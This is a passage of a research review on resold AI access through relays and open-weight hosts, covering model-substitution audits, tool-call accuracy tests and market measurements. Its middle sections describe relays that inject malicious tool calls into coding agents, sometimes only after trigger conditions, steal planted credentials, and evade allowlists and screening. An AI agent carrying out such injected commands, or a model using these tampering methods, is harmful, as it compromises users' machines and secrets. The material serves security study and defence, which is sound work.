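Archiving the answers seems the most useful of these steps, since anyone can then apply a better test later. The limit on response times looks far too strict. When Lin and colleagues measured GPT-4o's response times at its official endpoint, the standard deviation was 35% to 67% of the average, depending on the type of question, so OpenAI's own service would probably have failed. LLMmap's false alarms would also rule out some endpoints that serve the genuine model. The checks require official answers, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that co-authors in supported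 countries run those queries, but these co-authors might as well run the whole experiment.

Testing sites such as Hvoy and CCTest offer automated checks to people without official access, and some sellers now display "model verification passed" badges. Wu and colleagues reviewed public descriptions of monitoring sites and found neither the validation data nor the false-alarm rates that a buyer needs to interpret a score. A badge also shows only how the endpoint performed on the day of the test. In their own audit, five of the 20 relays changed status within three weeks.

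## Audits of companies that host open-weight models

Auditors of open-weight hosts can compare a host's answers with those produced by the developer's published weights. Most hosts are ordinary companies, and some served demand that DeepSeek couldn't meet in 2025. Even so, their answers often differ from the reference answers, and it can be hard to find out why.

### Eleven of 31 Llama endpoints

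In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues ran their two-sample test on 31 endpoints at nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. They compared the endpoints' answers with those from Meta's published weights, run at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. The prompts asked the models to continue Wikipedia passages. The two smaller models were also tested on coding tasks and general instructions.

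An endpoint failed if its answers differed from both references at the 1% significance level in at least five of ten repeated tests. This would almost never happen by chance. Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate.

A host can fail an audit even if it serves the right model. The output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from that of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. But Perplexity's answers were also unusually alike. In three continuations of the same passage, they gave the same publisher and year each time, while those from Meta's weights varied. Meta's weights would also produce such similar answers if the host used a lower temperature than the auditors had requested.

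A genuine model can also fail a test because the host has added a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's message. When *AgentProv* tested five models with such prompts, the two-sample test wrongly rejected the genuine model 67% of the time, the rank-based test 53%, and the paper's own tool-choice test 7%. The 11 failures therefore don't establish that any host had swapped the model.

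One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The team worked at Stanford and did not show its results to any host before publication. Together disclosed that it used quantization, an optimisation that could change the answers. Only one other host disclosed an optimisation that could do so.

### Moonshot's test of tool calls

AI agents act through tool calls. The model writes a structured request, such as the name of a search program and the words to look up, and the agent's software carries it out. The request must follow a schema, which describes the permitted fields.

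After users complained about tool calls in its Kimi K2 model, Moonshot began testing other companies' versions. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API, using two measures:

- Trigger similarity is the extent to which the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. If Moonshot's API calls a tool on A requests, the host on B, and both on C, the score is 2C/(A + B).
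- Schema accuracy is the share of the host's tool calls that fit the schema.

Because of random variation, Moonshot's API averaged only 84% similarity with itself on K2 0905. Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. In November 2025, 10 of 12 outside hosts met that standard. The other two, Groq and Nebius, scored 69.5% and 50.6%. Nebius's copy called tools 644 times, compared with 1,274 for Moonshot's.

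Schema accuracy varied more, and a host could do well on one model and badly on another:

| Host or software | Schema accuracy, K2 0905 | Schema accuracy, K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

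vLLM and SGLang are free programs for running models, and many hosts use them. Four hosts scored between 72% and 73% on K2 0905, close to what these programs achieved by themselves. Those hosts may simply have been running the standard software.

Moonshot's API has an advantage in the schema test because it uses a component called the Enforcer, which prevents the model from calling a tool that the user hasn't offered. The published weights don't include the Enforcer, so the test compares other hosts with Moonshot's full service rather than with the published model alone.

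### How the right weights failed the test

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when a contributor to the program ran the genuine K2 0905 weights through Moonshot's test. The model produced 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's API produced 1,286. Since it attempted only 248 calls in all, its trigger similarity can't have been higher than 32%. An outside auditor could easily have concluded that the host had substituted a much weaker model.

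The contributor found three faults:

1. K2's chat template needs a setting that marks where the model's reply should begin. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only settings that the template's code explicitly declares, and K2's code didn't declare this one. The model therefore continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering.
2. When an earlier message was empty, vLLM converted it into a list. K2's template expected text, so it printed the list's programming code into the prompt.
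3. K2 sometimes labelled a tool call "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2". vLLM's parser, the part that reads tool calls out of the model's text, expected the longer form and threw the whole call away.

Moonshot fixed most of the problem by correcting the template. On the same test, with the same weights, K2 then made 1,007 valid calls, and its trigger similarity was 83.6%, about the same as when Moonshot's API was compared with itself. Most of the remaining errors seem to have been calls to tools that the user hadn't offered, which the Enforcer would have blocked.

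### What changed after Moonshot published scores

Moonshot advised hosts to update their software, correct the labels of earlier tool calls and force the output to fit the schema. It also found that incorrect sampling settings, such as the wrong temperature, explained many of the strange benchmark scores users reported for K2 Thinking. Its own API now enforces the right settings.

The verifier's successor came out alongside Kimi K2.6. According to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, it adds tests of image reading, coding and long mathematical answers, and hosts get early access to models so they can find faults before launch. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. Moonshot also promised a public leaderboard to encourage hosts to put accuracy first.

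MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built a similar test for its own models. In January 2026, GMICloud's copy of MiniMax M2.1 returned a valid response to only 83.7% of requests, even with up to ten attempts at each, while every other host reached at least 99%. But MiniMax's own endpoint for M2.5 scored 95.6% on schema accuracy in April, below the 98% MiniMax expects from a correct installation. Since then, MiniMax's published tables have covered only its own endpoints.

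Both developers sell access to the models they test. Moonshot AI's newsletter *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) advertises the "major performance boost" that customers get from the company's official API. Moonshot chose both the tests and the reference, and it gains when customers distrust other hosts. This doesn't make the scores wrong, and anyone can rerun part of the test.

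### gpt-oss in August 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Within a week, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, had run the model 32 times at each host on the problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) lists the median scores. Six hosts reached 93.3%, or 28 of the 30 problems. Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80% and CompactifAI 36.7%.

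CompactifAI openly sells heavily compressed models, and the compression probably explains its score. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the customer's reasoning effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort instead of high. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's score rose to 93.3%. By 20 August, Groq had also caught up, but Amazon had fallen to 80%.

Clark (2025), writing for OpenRouter in *Provider Variance*, argues that hosts need time to get a new model running well, and reports that the spread between hosts for gpt-oss had narrowed considerably by September. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* supports this, finding that hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. OpenRouter paid for Epoch AI's credits on its platform, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

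The problem persists at some hosts. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) started an index that compares hosts with its own installation of the official weights. On a test of tool calling, some hosts of gpt-oss-120b, which was then a year old, scored 22%, while the reference scored 37%. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it.

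### One confirmed swap among 96 endpoints

Accuracy scores can't establish which model a host is running. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tested hosts' models by asking for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" and comparing them with the usual answers of 94 models. The audit covered 96 endpoints of 13 open-weight models on OpenRouter and cost $7.20. It found that 92 endpoints matched the model they were listed as.

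One endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost certainly running Google's Gemma 4. Its replies usually identified it as Gemma, and its token counts matched Gemma's. Each developer's models split text into tokens differently. Three test messages were billed as 20, 43 and 24 input tokens, the same as at other hosts of Gemma, whereas Maverick would have used 15, 40 and 21. The host said it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release but did not explain the token counts. On the day of the audit, the endpoint apparently received four out of ten requests for Maverick that didn't specify a host. OpenRouter no longer listed it by 20 October.

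The other three mismatches are less clear. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2, but so did other hosts' copies of K2.5 when Parikh turned their reasoning off. The other two remain unresolved, and one of them involves Mistral's own API for Mistral Small 3.2.

Parikh also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model. This test flagged 22 endpoints, 18 of which still matched the claimed model. This suggests that hosts often serve the same model differently but rarely replace it with another. The figure of 92 doesn't rule out quantization, which text-based tests often miss.

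### The causes, and how much quantization matters

Low output limits are among the more damaging causes of poor results. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and if the host stops it early, the user gets an incomplete answer or none. Artificial Analysis found that the GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest limits scored half the reference result or less on hard science questions. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers off below their advertised limit. A shortened context window can similarly harm results on long documents, because part of the text never reaches the model.

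Overload can also make a host's model look less capable. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that GLM-4.6's scores ranged from around 80% to below 40% across 15 hosts in Epoch AI's test. But Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the host still returned an error after several attempts, so some of the low scores reflect refused requests.

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that some hosts reported success but returned an empty reply, which a customer's program could mistake for the model's answer. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, the routing service that supplied the data.

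*Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026) reports that faulty parsers are more often to blame for bad tool calls than quantization, which customers often suspect first. It adds that OpenRouter has seen no measurable effect on tool calls from quantization alone. Some 4-bit hosts scored better than 8-bit ones, and Moonshot itself publishes Kimi K2 weights in a 4-bit format. OpenRouter depends on these hosts, so it has a reason to judge them favorably, but the vLLM case and the laboratory results on 8-bit copies support the same conclusion.

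This doesn't mean that quantization is harmless. Moonshot includes long mathematics problems in its newer test because short benchmarks can miss the damage.

### Reference answers, disclosure, certification and routing

Published reference answers let customers run their own checks. Moonshot has released half of its test requests along with its API's results, and OpenAI provides a compatibility test for gpt-oss. Hosts can also use public questions to find their own mistakes, although a dishonest host could prepare for them. Artificial Analysis publishes the full commands for its reference installations, which is better still because others can repeat the comparison without relying on a developer's API.

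Comparing a host's output with a good reference won't always reveal the cause of a difference. Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero and found that some matched the reference much more closely than others. A poor match could have come from heavy quantization or just a different chat template.

Disclosing numerical precision takes hosts almost no effort, but it would help customers less than they might expect. OpenRouter already lists the precision that hosts declare, and the host that served Gemma under the name Maverick declared 8 bits for that endpoint. Since precision seems to predict accuracy poorly, hosts should also disclose their template, output limit, default reasoning setting and software version.

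Developers are well placed to certify hosts because they know how their models should run. But they also compete with those hosts, so an independent evaluator should run the tests and test the developer's own endpoint too. A certificate would need frequent renewal. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) reports large differences in stability within single hosts as well as between them.

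Routers can act on poor results without the hosts' cooperation. Since March 2026, OpenRouter has moved hosts with unusually low speed, tool-call reliability or benchmark scores to the back of the queue for requests that involve tools. According to Oliva, this cut the rate of faulty tool calls in the first days by 88% for GLM-5 and 36% for gpt-oss-120b.

According to OpenRouter's *Auto Exacto* documentation, the benchmark cut-off is two standard deviations below the median score from about the first three weeks of a model's testing. That may be too low if testing starts at launch, when hosts make the most mistakes. Customers who sort by price bypass the system. The system also ranks hosts by performance without checking which model they run, so a host that substitutes a better model could move up the ranking.

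## Field tests for relays that steal or alter data

To look for theft and tampering, researchers have to send a relay something worth stealing, then run whatever it returns on an isolated machine. Testing a relay's answers can't reveal an operator who only copies customers' passwords, and the audits described so far would probably also miss an operator who alters one command in a thousand.

### Two encrypted connections and no signature

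A relay's customer has an encrypted connection to the relay, and the relay has another to the model's developer. Each connection proves who is at its other end, but *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither proves that an answer came from the model. The relay's operator can read or alter messages without breaking any encryption, because the customer chose to connect to the relay.

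When a relay buys its access from other resellers, each of them can read and change the text too. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) points out that the customer chooses only the first company in the chain and can't see the others.

If a developer signed its API responses, the signature would reveal any change a relay made. *your ai gateway is a skeleton key*, a blog post by the vendor Airia, reports that OpenAI doesn't sign its API responses. Anthropic signs the blocks that contain a model's extended reasoning, but not its text or tool calls.

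A relay that steals or alters data is a greater risk to someone using a coding agent than to someone chatting. An altered chat answer may mislead its reader, but it does nothing to the reader's computer by itself. A coding agent runs the tool call it receives, sends the result back to the model and waits for the next call, often dozens of times per task. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that these calls have the same authority as the developer, so they can run commands and install software. The agent also sends the relay the contents of files it opens and the output of commands, which may contain passwords the developer never meant to share.

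The damage can be hard to see afterwards. Luo and colleagues altered models' code edits in 60 cases based on real bug fixes for Django, a popular web framework. The altered code failed a hidden security check in 69% of cases, compared with 10.5% without tampering, but passed the public tests only somewhat less often than the untampered code. When the researchers had the same model reword the altered responses to sound natural, Model Equality Testing flagged only 54% of the runs.

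### Planted credentials at 428 relays

The largest field test is Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 paid relays on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, which summarises the full paper, describes the procedure:

1. The researchers opened an account at each relay and connected a coding agent to it inside an isolated test environment.
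2. The agent worked on tasks that required it to run commands, install packages and edit files.
3. The environment carried out every tool call that came back, while monitoring software watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed anything suspicious. A relay counted as injecting malicious code only if a tool call now contained a command or software package under an attacker's control.

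To detect theft, the researchers also planted credentials, called canaries, in the traffic. A canary is a working key with no legitimate use, so anyone who uses it must have copied it. The researchers planted keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which logs their use, and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet containing less than $50.

| What happened | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
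| Malicious code appeared in a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| The malicious code appeared only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The same relay may appear in several rows, so between 18 and 27 of the 428 relays showed some sign of theft or tampering.

The results don't show that paid relays are safer than free ones. Code injection occurred at one of the 28 paid relays (3.6%) and at 2% of the free ones, but the paid sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 0.1% to 18%. No one used a credential planted at a paid relay, but a sample of 28 would contain no such cases about 30% of the time even if the true rate were the same as at free relays.

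These counts are a lower bound for the relays tested, because some may have stolen or altered data only under conditions that the researchers never met. One relay injected code only after the first 50 requests, so a ten-request check would have found nothing wrong. Another did so only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. A longer test would catch the first relay, but it would catch the second only if it happened to meet both conditions. Buyers of downloaded models have the same problem with backdoor triggers.

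The planted credentials also reveal only thieves who use them. The test would have missed an operator who stored the keys for later or only wanted to sell customers' prompts. When someone did use a key, the thief may have been further up the chain than the tested relay. The 17 cases therefore show that credentials leaked somewhere along those routes, but not that 17 operators were dishonest.

The counts also can't be extended to the whole market, because most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services.

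### Leaked keys and badly secured relays

Even an honest operator can expose customers by adding a stolen key to the relay's pool or buying from a supplier whose server someone else controls. Liu and colleagues tested both possibilities with decoys.

The researchers first leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that relay operators use. Other people ran 100 million tokens of GPT-5.4 through it, including more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a relay operator had picked up the key, an unrelated person was using it, or it had entered a longer chain of resellers.

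They then set up relays with known security flaws or weak passwords, spread over 20 web domains and 20 network addresses. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, these drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts. Many attempts were probably automated scans, but some decoys joined working relay chains and received real customers' traffic. They handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials in 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a malicious operator could have taken over the user's machine by altering a single command.

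The sessions belonged to strangers who could not have known that their requests had reached a research decoy. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers. The 91% figure applies to people whose traffic ended up at a badly secured relay, and they may be less careful than most Codex users.

People who run their own relay avoid an unknown operator, but the software can still have flaws. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular free relay program, that collected credentials from the machines that installed them. A separate flaw let anyone with an account on a LiteLLM relay make the relay send its API keys to an address they chose. The developers released fixes in August.

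### Malicious tool calls in four coding agents

Liu and colleagues' field test found that some relays send malicious commands. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether coding agents would carry out such commands.

The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running hostile code, introducing bugs, stealing private data and installing compromised software. They tested these calls on three real programming tasks with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They recorded a normal run of each task, then replayed the recorded responses through their own relay so that random variation in the model's answers wouldn't affect the results. During each replay, they inserted one malicious tool call at a random point. They used four insertion methods, ranging from replacing the model's whole response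 to blending the malicious call into natural-sounding text. Each configuration required 1,200 runs.

None of the agents blocked any of the malicious calls, either under settings that let them act without approval or under several more cautious ones. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, which have no effect on a call that the relay adds afterwards. Some agents have a built-in AI reviewer, but its requests also went through the relay.

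The study left out Claude Code's default mode, which asks a person to approve actions, so it doesn't show how often an attentive programmer would catch a malicious command. The researchers also invented the calls themselves rather than sampling what criminals send. The zero result is still informative because it held for four differently built agents and, in a separate test, for four models behind Claude Code. In that test, the share of tasks completed fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points, so many users would have had no reason to suspect anything.

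### Defences that a user can adopt alone

The simplest defence is to block risky actions by default. A small program on the user's machine checks each tool call before the agent runs it, and refuses any command that downloads from a website or installs a package not on an approved list. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless commands, but a similar list stopped only 31% to 44% of the malicious samples tested by Fu and colleagues.

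The difference probably comes from the kinds of attack. Liu and colleagues' samples all changed a download address or a package name, which such a list is designed to catch. Of Fu and colleagues' 400 malicious calls, 123 wrote or edited files, and an edit can do harm without mentioning a website or package. An attacker who knows about the list can also evade it by placing the harmful file on an approved site. When Liu and colleagues assumed such an attacker, every sample got through.

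The check also has to block anything it can't read. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* warns that if a user's checking script crashes in Claude Code, the agent carries on as if there were no script. The command then runs if the session doesn't require approvals.

Screening flags responses that seem unusual, such as a command with a suspicious structure. Liu and colleagues' version flagged 89% of simple injections but only about half of the injections that substituted a package or waited for a trigger. It also flagged 6.7% of harmless calls, or about 13 false alarms in a 200-call session. When they limited false alarms to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the simple injections and almost none of the package substitutions.

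A second AI model can do the screening instead, as long as its requests don't go through the same relay. Fu and colleagues tested four reviewer models, which stopped 39% to 64% of malicious calls, depending on the model and the kind of injection. All four were Chinese models accessed through official endpoints, so a user in China who relies on a relay for Claude could probably use them directly. But the reviewers didn't check calls that edited existing files, so they would have missed many planted bugs.

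A tamper-evident log records each request and response so that nobody can change the record later without detection. Each entry takes up about 1.26 kilobytes. The log doesn't prevent attacks, but after an incident it can show which sessions and credentials went through a particular relay. It can't show what the model originally wrote, because it contains only what the relay delivered.

These defences all check whether a command looks dangerous. They cannot verify that it came from the model, so they may miss a harmful edit that looks like ordinary code.

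### Signatures that need the developer

Luo and colleagues built a system in which the model's developer signs each tool call and a small program on the user's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. Relays often rearrange a response's formatting for harmless reasons, which would break a signature on the exact text. The system therefore signs a short summary of what matters:

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

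Here q is the request and c is the part of the response that the agent will act on. The function κ removes differences in formatting, and H hashes the result. The session number s and turn number t stop a relay from reusing an old signed response. If the relay changes the request or the tool call, the hashes no longer match and the user's program does not act on the response.

A dishonest relay could remove the signature, so the developer must always sign, and the user's program must be set in advance to require a signature. The program also needs the developer's public key from a source that the relay can't alter. Users who can reach the developer's website can get the key there. Others would have to receive it with the checking program.

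In tests on new-api, a widely used relay program, the system rejected every tampered response and no honest ones, and increased response time by 0.0167%. It covers only tool calls, not ordinary text, so protecting an agent that runs code copied from a chat answer would require a broader version. Each developer can start signing independently, but users can't use the system until the developer does.

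*The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026) proposes a related standard in which the signature also covers the model's name. It is an individual's draft from August, and no standards body has adopted it. The signature covers the exact text of a response, so a relay that reformats answers would break it. Flores acknowledges that a company could still sign a false model name, but the customer would then have evidence of the false claim.

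If OpenAI or Anthropic signed the model's name in each response, a relay's customer could detect a substituted model from a single response, without fingerprinting. But neither company has much reason to do this for customers who are evading its regional bans. They probably have a stronger commercial reason to do it for customers of documented routers, who have the same problem and break no rules.

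Signatures also don't prevent theft, because the relay reads the request before the developer receives it. Luo and colleagues add encryption that hides the message from the relay but leaves the model's name readable, which again requires the developer's help. Xie and colleagues instead run the relay's message handling in attested hardware. This requires only the operator's cooperation, but an operator who steals credentials is unlikely to cooperate. Without help from the developer or the operator, users can keep passwords out of any folder the agent can open, give the agent keys with narrow permissions, and replace any key that has passed through a relay they no longer trust.

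## Measurements of the market for resold access

The field tests covered 428 relays, a small part of the market. In September 2026, the security company Team Cymru published a much larger count, based on internet scans for servers running relay software. It confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and the total later passed 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026).

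### What the scan found

Of the first 10,867 relays, 9,456 ran a program called sub2api and 1,353 ran its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. A developer who goes by Wei-Shaw publishes both for free on GitHub. Sub2api converts AI subscriptions into API access and bills each user separately. Its page lists 26 commercial sponsors, 15 of which sell model access through relays. Another seven sell residential proxies, which send traffic through home internet connections so that it looks like an ordinary household's.

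The relays were spread over 457 networks, and no single company hosted more than about 11% of them. A crackdown by one host would therefore have removed only a small part of the supply.

These results are hard to reconcile with Lenhard's finding that almost every relay he looked at ran one-api or new-api. In Team Cymru's first count, sub2api and Claude Relay Service made up 99.5% of the total. Team Cymru may have searched mainly for those two programs, and a scan can only recognise software it is designed to detect. Or the two investigations may have covered different parts of the supply chain, since a shop that runs new-api can buy its access from a pool of accounts that runs sub2api. If so, the scan missed many shops, and some of the relays it found have only other relays as customers.

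### Servers, addresses and customers

A scan counts servers that respond in a recognisable way, including some that sell nothing. Cimpanu (2026), in *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*, notes that companies typically use such gateways to store repeated queries and cut their token costs. Some Chinese programmers also run private relays so that strangers don't see their prompts. Team Cymru examined 100 of the servers and found them passing traffic, mostly from China, to Western AI services. This supports its description of them as relays, but private and commercial relays in China would produce the same traffic.

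One seller can run many servers, and a server that moves to a new address can be counted twice. The increase from 10,867 to more than 80,000 may therefore reflect a longer or wider search as well as growth in the market.

Traffic records give a rough idea of how many people use the relays. Team Cymru found that over 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong had connected to a cluster of 304 relays on rented servers in the United States, or about 13 addresses per relay. At that rate, 10,867 relays would have connections from about 140,000 addresses, and 80,000 relays from about a million. These estimates are very rough, because Team Cymru may have picked the cluster for being busy, and one address can connect to several relays.

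The number of addresses isn't the number of customers either. Over eight days in late August, the addresses in the cluster uploaded about 14 terabytes, or roughly 440 megabytes per address per day. A long request from a coding agent might contain 60,000 tokens, or about 240 kilobytes of text, which would mean around 1,800 requests per address per day. One programmer running several agents could send that many, but so could an office or a small reseller behind a single address.

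Other estimates of the market's size are weaker. IANS relays a report of "tens of thousands" of resellers in China but gives no method. The blogger gogoduck912 cites an estimate of more than 150,000 active relay platforms at the end of 2024, and adds that nobody has done an audited census. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun claimed 1.7 million registered users for his relay, B.AI, six days after launching it on 1 May 2026, according to Tech Planet's *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利*. Sun was subsidising it by at least 100,000 yuan a day, so many of those users may have signed up only for free tokens.

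Hundreds of thousands of users seems plausible on this evidence, though the true number could be several times higher or lower. There is no comparable evidence for estimating revenue.

### Why coding produces so many uploads

Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru said this could be consistent with automated, large-scale querying, but it couldn't read the prompts and so couldn't confirm distillation or other abuse.

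Ordinary coding would produce about the same ratio. A model's API normally doesn't store a conversation between requests, so a coding agent sends the whole history each time, including the files it has opened and the output of its commands. If the history averages 60,000 tokens and each reply is 1,000 tokens, the agent uploads 60 times as much text as it downloads. Caching lowers the price of a request by letting the developer's server reuse its earlier work on the same text, but the agent still has to upload that text.

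Someone collecting training data with short questions and long answers would download more than they uploaded, the opposite of this pattern. But traffic from someone collecting coding examples would look the same as a programmer's. The ratio therefore suggests that the relays carried long prompts, probably for coding, but it doesn't show what customers did with the answers.

The 304 relays in the cluster had a much lower ratio, about two to one. Their customers may have used them more for chat or image generation, and some of the traffic may have been unrelated to AI.

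### From account merchants to developers

The trade starts with merchants who register accounts in bulk. They need email addresses, foreign phone numbers and payment cards, all of which other merchants sell. IANS reports that some resellers use email addresses left over from cryptocurrency ventures. Lenhard describes virtual credit cards designed to pass American and European billing checks.

Identity checks have added another kind of supplier. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, an article by Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes agents who travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people willing to complete a check in person. The account is based on informal conversations and desk research, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

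The next link is the account pool, whose operator combines dozens or hundreds of accounts behind one address and switches to another when the developer bans one. The relay then adds a payment page and customer support, and sells access to programmers, companies and smaller resellers. According to Tech Planet, agents who bring in customers typically keep 20% to 40% of the sales.

Qian says almost nobody runs the whole chain, but Lenhard found that many operators run both a pool and a relay. Either way, a relay operator whose accounts get banned can buy more from another merchant.

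Some resold access is bought through ordinary contracts. A practitioner told Tech Planet that authorised wholesalers buy access from companies such as OpenAI and Google and resell it to relays below the retail price. Other resellers set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East or the United States to sign business agreements with Anthropic or Amazon, according to IANS. These accounts may pay their bills in full, which would make them harder to spot than a batch of free trials.

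One operator put the cost of starting a relay at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, or roughly $300 to $700, in China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026). The article also mentions a factory worker who built a relay by following a tutorial and took in about 1,000 to 10,000 yuan a day in customers' top-ups.

### Why resold tokens are cheap

Low prices have several sources, and they differ in who pays for the discount.

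| Source of the discount | How it works | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared subscriptions | Many customers use one flat-price plan | The model's developer |
| Free trials | The seller registers many accounts and collects the free credit | The model's developer |
| Employees' keys | Staff connect an employer's cheap or unlimited access to a relay | The employer |
| Stolen cards, keys or servers | The seller uses access that someone else pays for | The victim, or the developer if the victim recovers the money |
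| Substituted models | The customer pays for an expensive model and gets a cheaper one | The customer |
| Inflated token counts | The relay charges for more tokens than the customer used | The customer |

Shared subscriptions work because developers set a flat price on the assumption that most subscribers won't use their full allowance. Qian describes sellers dividing a $200-a-month Claude Max plan among several users, each with an hourly quota. A relay operator told China Newsweek that his relay had served dozens of people from one account in a single day and that he believed this was legal.

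Free trials give much less per account. Qian puts Anthropic's free credit at $5, so sellers need a steady supply of new identities. Stolen access is even cheaper. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes attackers who used public internet search tools to find exposed AI servers and tried to break into them within hours of the servers appearing in the results. Lenhard also describes sellers who use up an account's credit and then reverse the card payment, and others who route requests through companies' support chatbots.

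Substituted models belong in a separate category because the seller offers the discount by delivering a different model from the one advertised. The audits of resellers found apparent cases, but they can't show what share of the market's low prices comes from substitution.

### Prices and the arithmetic behind them

Lenhard tracked 49 relays and ranked them by their median discount from the official price. The ten cheapest gave discounts of 94.1% to 97.8%, but they are a poor guide to the typical price. Lenhard published the figures through Vectoral, which benefits commercially if token fraud looks like a serious problem. Qian puts the usual price at one yuan per dollar of tokens, and the range at 70% to 90% below official prices. Some sellers in the CISPA audit charged more than the developer did.

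Lenhard's sample package offers $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan (about $61), a discount of about 98%. This fits the top of the ranking but not the mistaken $0.13 rate printed beside it. Even if that rate meant 13 cents per dollar of usage, the discount would be only 87%.

A 98% discount is hard to explain by the more innocent sources of supply alone. To break even on a $200 subscription at that price, a seller would need to get about $11,000 of usage from it in a month. At Qian's price of one yuan per dollar, $1,400 would be enough. A seller who filled the package with $5 free credits would need 667 accounts and could spend at most nine US cents on each, including the phone number. Both are possible, but stolen access, substituted models and inflated counts would make the price much easier to offer. An operator quoted by China Newsweek similarly says that a relay whose costs are below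 a tenth of the official price is basically relying on illicit supply.

A low price per token doesn't always mean a low bill. Relays that rotate accounts often lose the cache, as Qian points out, because the next account has no stored copy of the conversation. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, losing the cache makes that text ten times as expensive, so a 90% discount would save the customer nothing on it. This could happen even at an honest relay, and it would particularly affect coding agents, which keep resending the same long history.

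### How customers pay

Many relays accept cryptocurrency as well as WeChat and Alipay. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40 of 100 services surveyed accepted it, mainly as stablecoins, which are designed to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. If the 100 were a random sample, the share in the whole market would probably be between 30% and 50%. The survey does not measure how much of the services' income comes from cryptocurrency.

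Chainalysis also found that payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose above normal levels in the days after American companies released new models. The company suggests that buyers were trying to get quick access to new abilities, but says the data can't confirm the cause. Programmers who wanted to try the latest model would produce the same rise. Chainalysis sells cryptocurrency-tracing tools to governments, so it gains if they see these payments as a security problem.

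### Whether relays sell customers' prompts

A relay's operator can store every prompt and answer, and the latest version of sub2api includes a prompt-auditing feature. Coding sessions would be the most useful records for training other models, because they contain real engineering problems and often show which solution worked.

Several sources say there is a trade in users' logs. Qian cites Chinese developers who say that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and make their real profit by selling logs. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China Newsweek that some people package users' full conversations, especially those about coding, and sell them to companies that develop models. China's Ministry of State Security made a similar claim in June.

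None of these accounts names a seller, a buyer or a price. They may also all come from the same talk within the trade, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Qian states that systematic collection and sale remain unverified.

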